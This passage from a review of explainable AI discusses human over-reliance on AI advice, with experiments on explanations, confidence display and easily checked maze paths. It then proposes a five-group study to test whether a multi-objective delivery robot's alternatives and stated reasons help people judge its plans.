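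Research on self-explaining systems is in a similar state. Beyer and colleagues reviewed 105 papers and found no standard evaluation. They report that many researchers preferred scores that software could calculate, because studies with people are slow and expensive. None of the work on self-explaining systems had tested whether explanations are robust, for example whether they stay much the same when the input changes slightly.

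Without a standard test of understanding, results are hard to compare. The software engineers' 76% and the 53% for the Ms. Pacman videos came from different questions, systems and people, so they don't show which explanation is better.

### Accepting wrong advice

A person who misunderstands a system may accept its mistakes. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) measures over-reliance as the share of an AI's wrong answers that a person accepts. Under-reliance means rejecting the AI's correct answers. By this measure, seeing alternatives more than halved over-reliance in the experiment by Sukkerd and colleagues.

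Calibrated confidence helps prevent over-reliance, because people tend to check what they are unsure about. Someone who feels equally sure of all their judgements has no reason to recheck the wrong ones.

Most experiments on over-reliance concern single recommendations instead of plans, and many have discouraging results. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), explaining an AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate on beer reviews and law school entrance test questions when it was wrong. When the AI was wrong about beer reviews, people were more accurate with explanations that adapted to the case than with explanations of the AI's preferred answer.

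iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes more recent research in which recommendations alone improved people's decisions. Adding a written rationale made people follow the advice more often, even when it was wrong, but did not improve the outcome.

A wrong explanation can do harm even when the advice is right. In *Don't be Fooled* (2024), an experiment with 160 people, those who got correct advice with incorrect explanations picked up faulty reasoning. Similarly, a robot that takes the right route but gives the wrong reason for it could lead its user to misjudge its next route.

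*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides the remedies into those that make people consider the evidence for themselves and those that help them understand the system and its reliability. One remedy of the first kind is to make people wait before they see the AI's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that, in an earlier experiment, such measures reduced over-reliance but also made people reject more good advice.

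A meta-analysis of 74 studies found that people working with an AI did no better on average than whichever of the two was better alone. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the same studies and found that people and AI together tended to do better than either alone when people saw explanations and also learned whether each decision had been right. The studies being compared also differ in other ways, so the feedback may not be the cause. A robot's users rarely get such feedback, because they never see how a route the robot didn't take would have turned out.

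*Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing the AI's confidence helped people follow the AI when it was right and reject it when it was wrong, while written explanations made little difference. This conflicts with the experiment on automated advice described earlier, in which a confidence note had no overall effect.

### When checking is easy

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of getting it right, so over-reliance isn't inevitable. Many explanations take about as much effort to check as doing the task, so it is not surprising that they don't reduce over-reliance.

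To test this, the researchers ran five experiments with 731 people. In the first four, participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people were on their own. In some conditions, a highlighted path showed the way to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, this path went through a wall.

Showing the path reduced over-reliance in large mazes (50 by 50 squares), which take a lot of effort to solve, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. Written directions for the same path, such as "left, up, right", were tedious to follow and didn't help. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, although only 15 people saw this version. People also over-relied less when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

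*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) similarly argues that an explanation is useful only if it helps people check the advice. This could also explain the results of Sukkerd and colleagues, since comparing the totals of two routes is much easier than finding a better route.

However, anyone can see that a path through a maze can't cross a wall. A plan made with the wrong weights breaks no such rule, so people have to know their own priorities to recognise that it doesn't suit them. The paths in the mazes also represented the AI's answers accurately. By contrast, if a robot's map is out of date, the totals for its plan and for the alternatives may all be wrong, and an easy check will then make a bad plan look good.

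### A fair test for a robot with several objectives

The following design would show whether the alternatives or the reasons help people, and whether people learn anything about the robot. It uses the delivery robot with its three objectives, and keeps the robot's weights the same throughout so that participants have something to learn.

As in the experiment by Sukkerd and colleagues, participants receive a list of prices to treat as their own priorities. The prices change from one question to the next, so the same robot suits the participant in some questions and not in others. Everyone sees the robot's route on a map with its three totals. Researchers randomly assign participants to five groups, which differ in what else they see:

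| Group | Additional information |
|---|---|
| Totals only | None |
| Alternatives | One to three other routes with their totals |
| Alternatives and reasons | The same routes, with sentences on what each would gain and lose and why the robot rejected it |
| Alternatives and empty text | The same routes, with equally long sentences that add nothing |
| Weights | The robot's own price for each objective, without alternatives |

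The group that sees alternatives without reasons is the most important control. If it does as well as the group with reasons, the written reasons are unnecessary. The group with empty text shows whether any plausible wording makes people more satisfied or more willing to accept a plan, and the last group shows whether a simple list of the robot's priorities would be enough. *Asking Smarter Questions* similarly varied the robot's questions and the explanations for them independently to separate their effects.

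After practice with feedback, participants do three tasks without feedback:

1. They accept or reject 16 plans, eight of which are not the best available at their prices. For two of these eight, none of the alternatives on the screen is cheaper either, so adding up costs won't expose the mistake. Researchers should report these two separately.
2. They predict which of two routes the robot will take in an unfamiliar building, with no explanation on the screen. In half of the pairs, the robot's choice differs from the one that the participant's prices favour, so people can't succeed by assuming that the robot shares their priorities.
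3. They look at deliveries that somebody has complained about, with a recent photograph of each corridor, and decide whether the weights are wrong, the map is out of date or the robot made a reasonable choice.

Participants rate their confidence after every answer. The measure of calibration is their average confidence when right minus their average confidence when wrong. Getting more answers right doesn't by itself raise this measure. Participants also rate their own understanding before the first task and after the last.

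The study would need more people than most earlier ones. Suppose that people who see only alternatives judge 75% of the unsuitable plans correctly, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 85% when they add reasons. At the usual 5% significance level, this takes about 250 independent answers per group. Eight answers from one person are not independent, and with a correlation of 0.2 between them, each group needs

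250 × (1 + 7 × 0.2) / 8 = 75 people

or 375 people in all.

Participants have good reason to stay alert when half of the plans are unsuitable. Some of them should therefore return for a longer session in which only one plan in 20 is unsuitable, and they should not be told about the change. Researchers could then see whether people still compare the alternatives after the robot has been right many times in a row.
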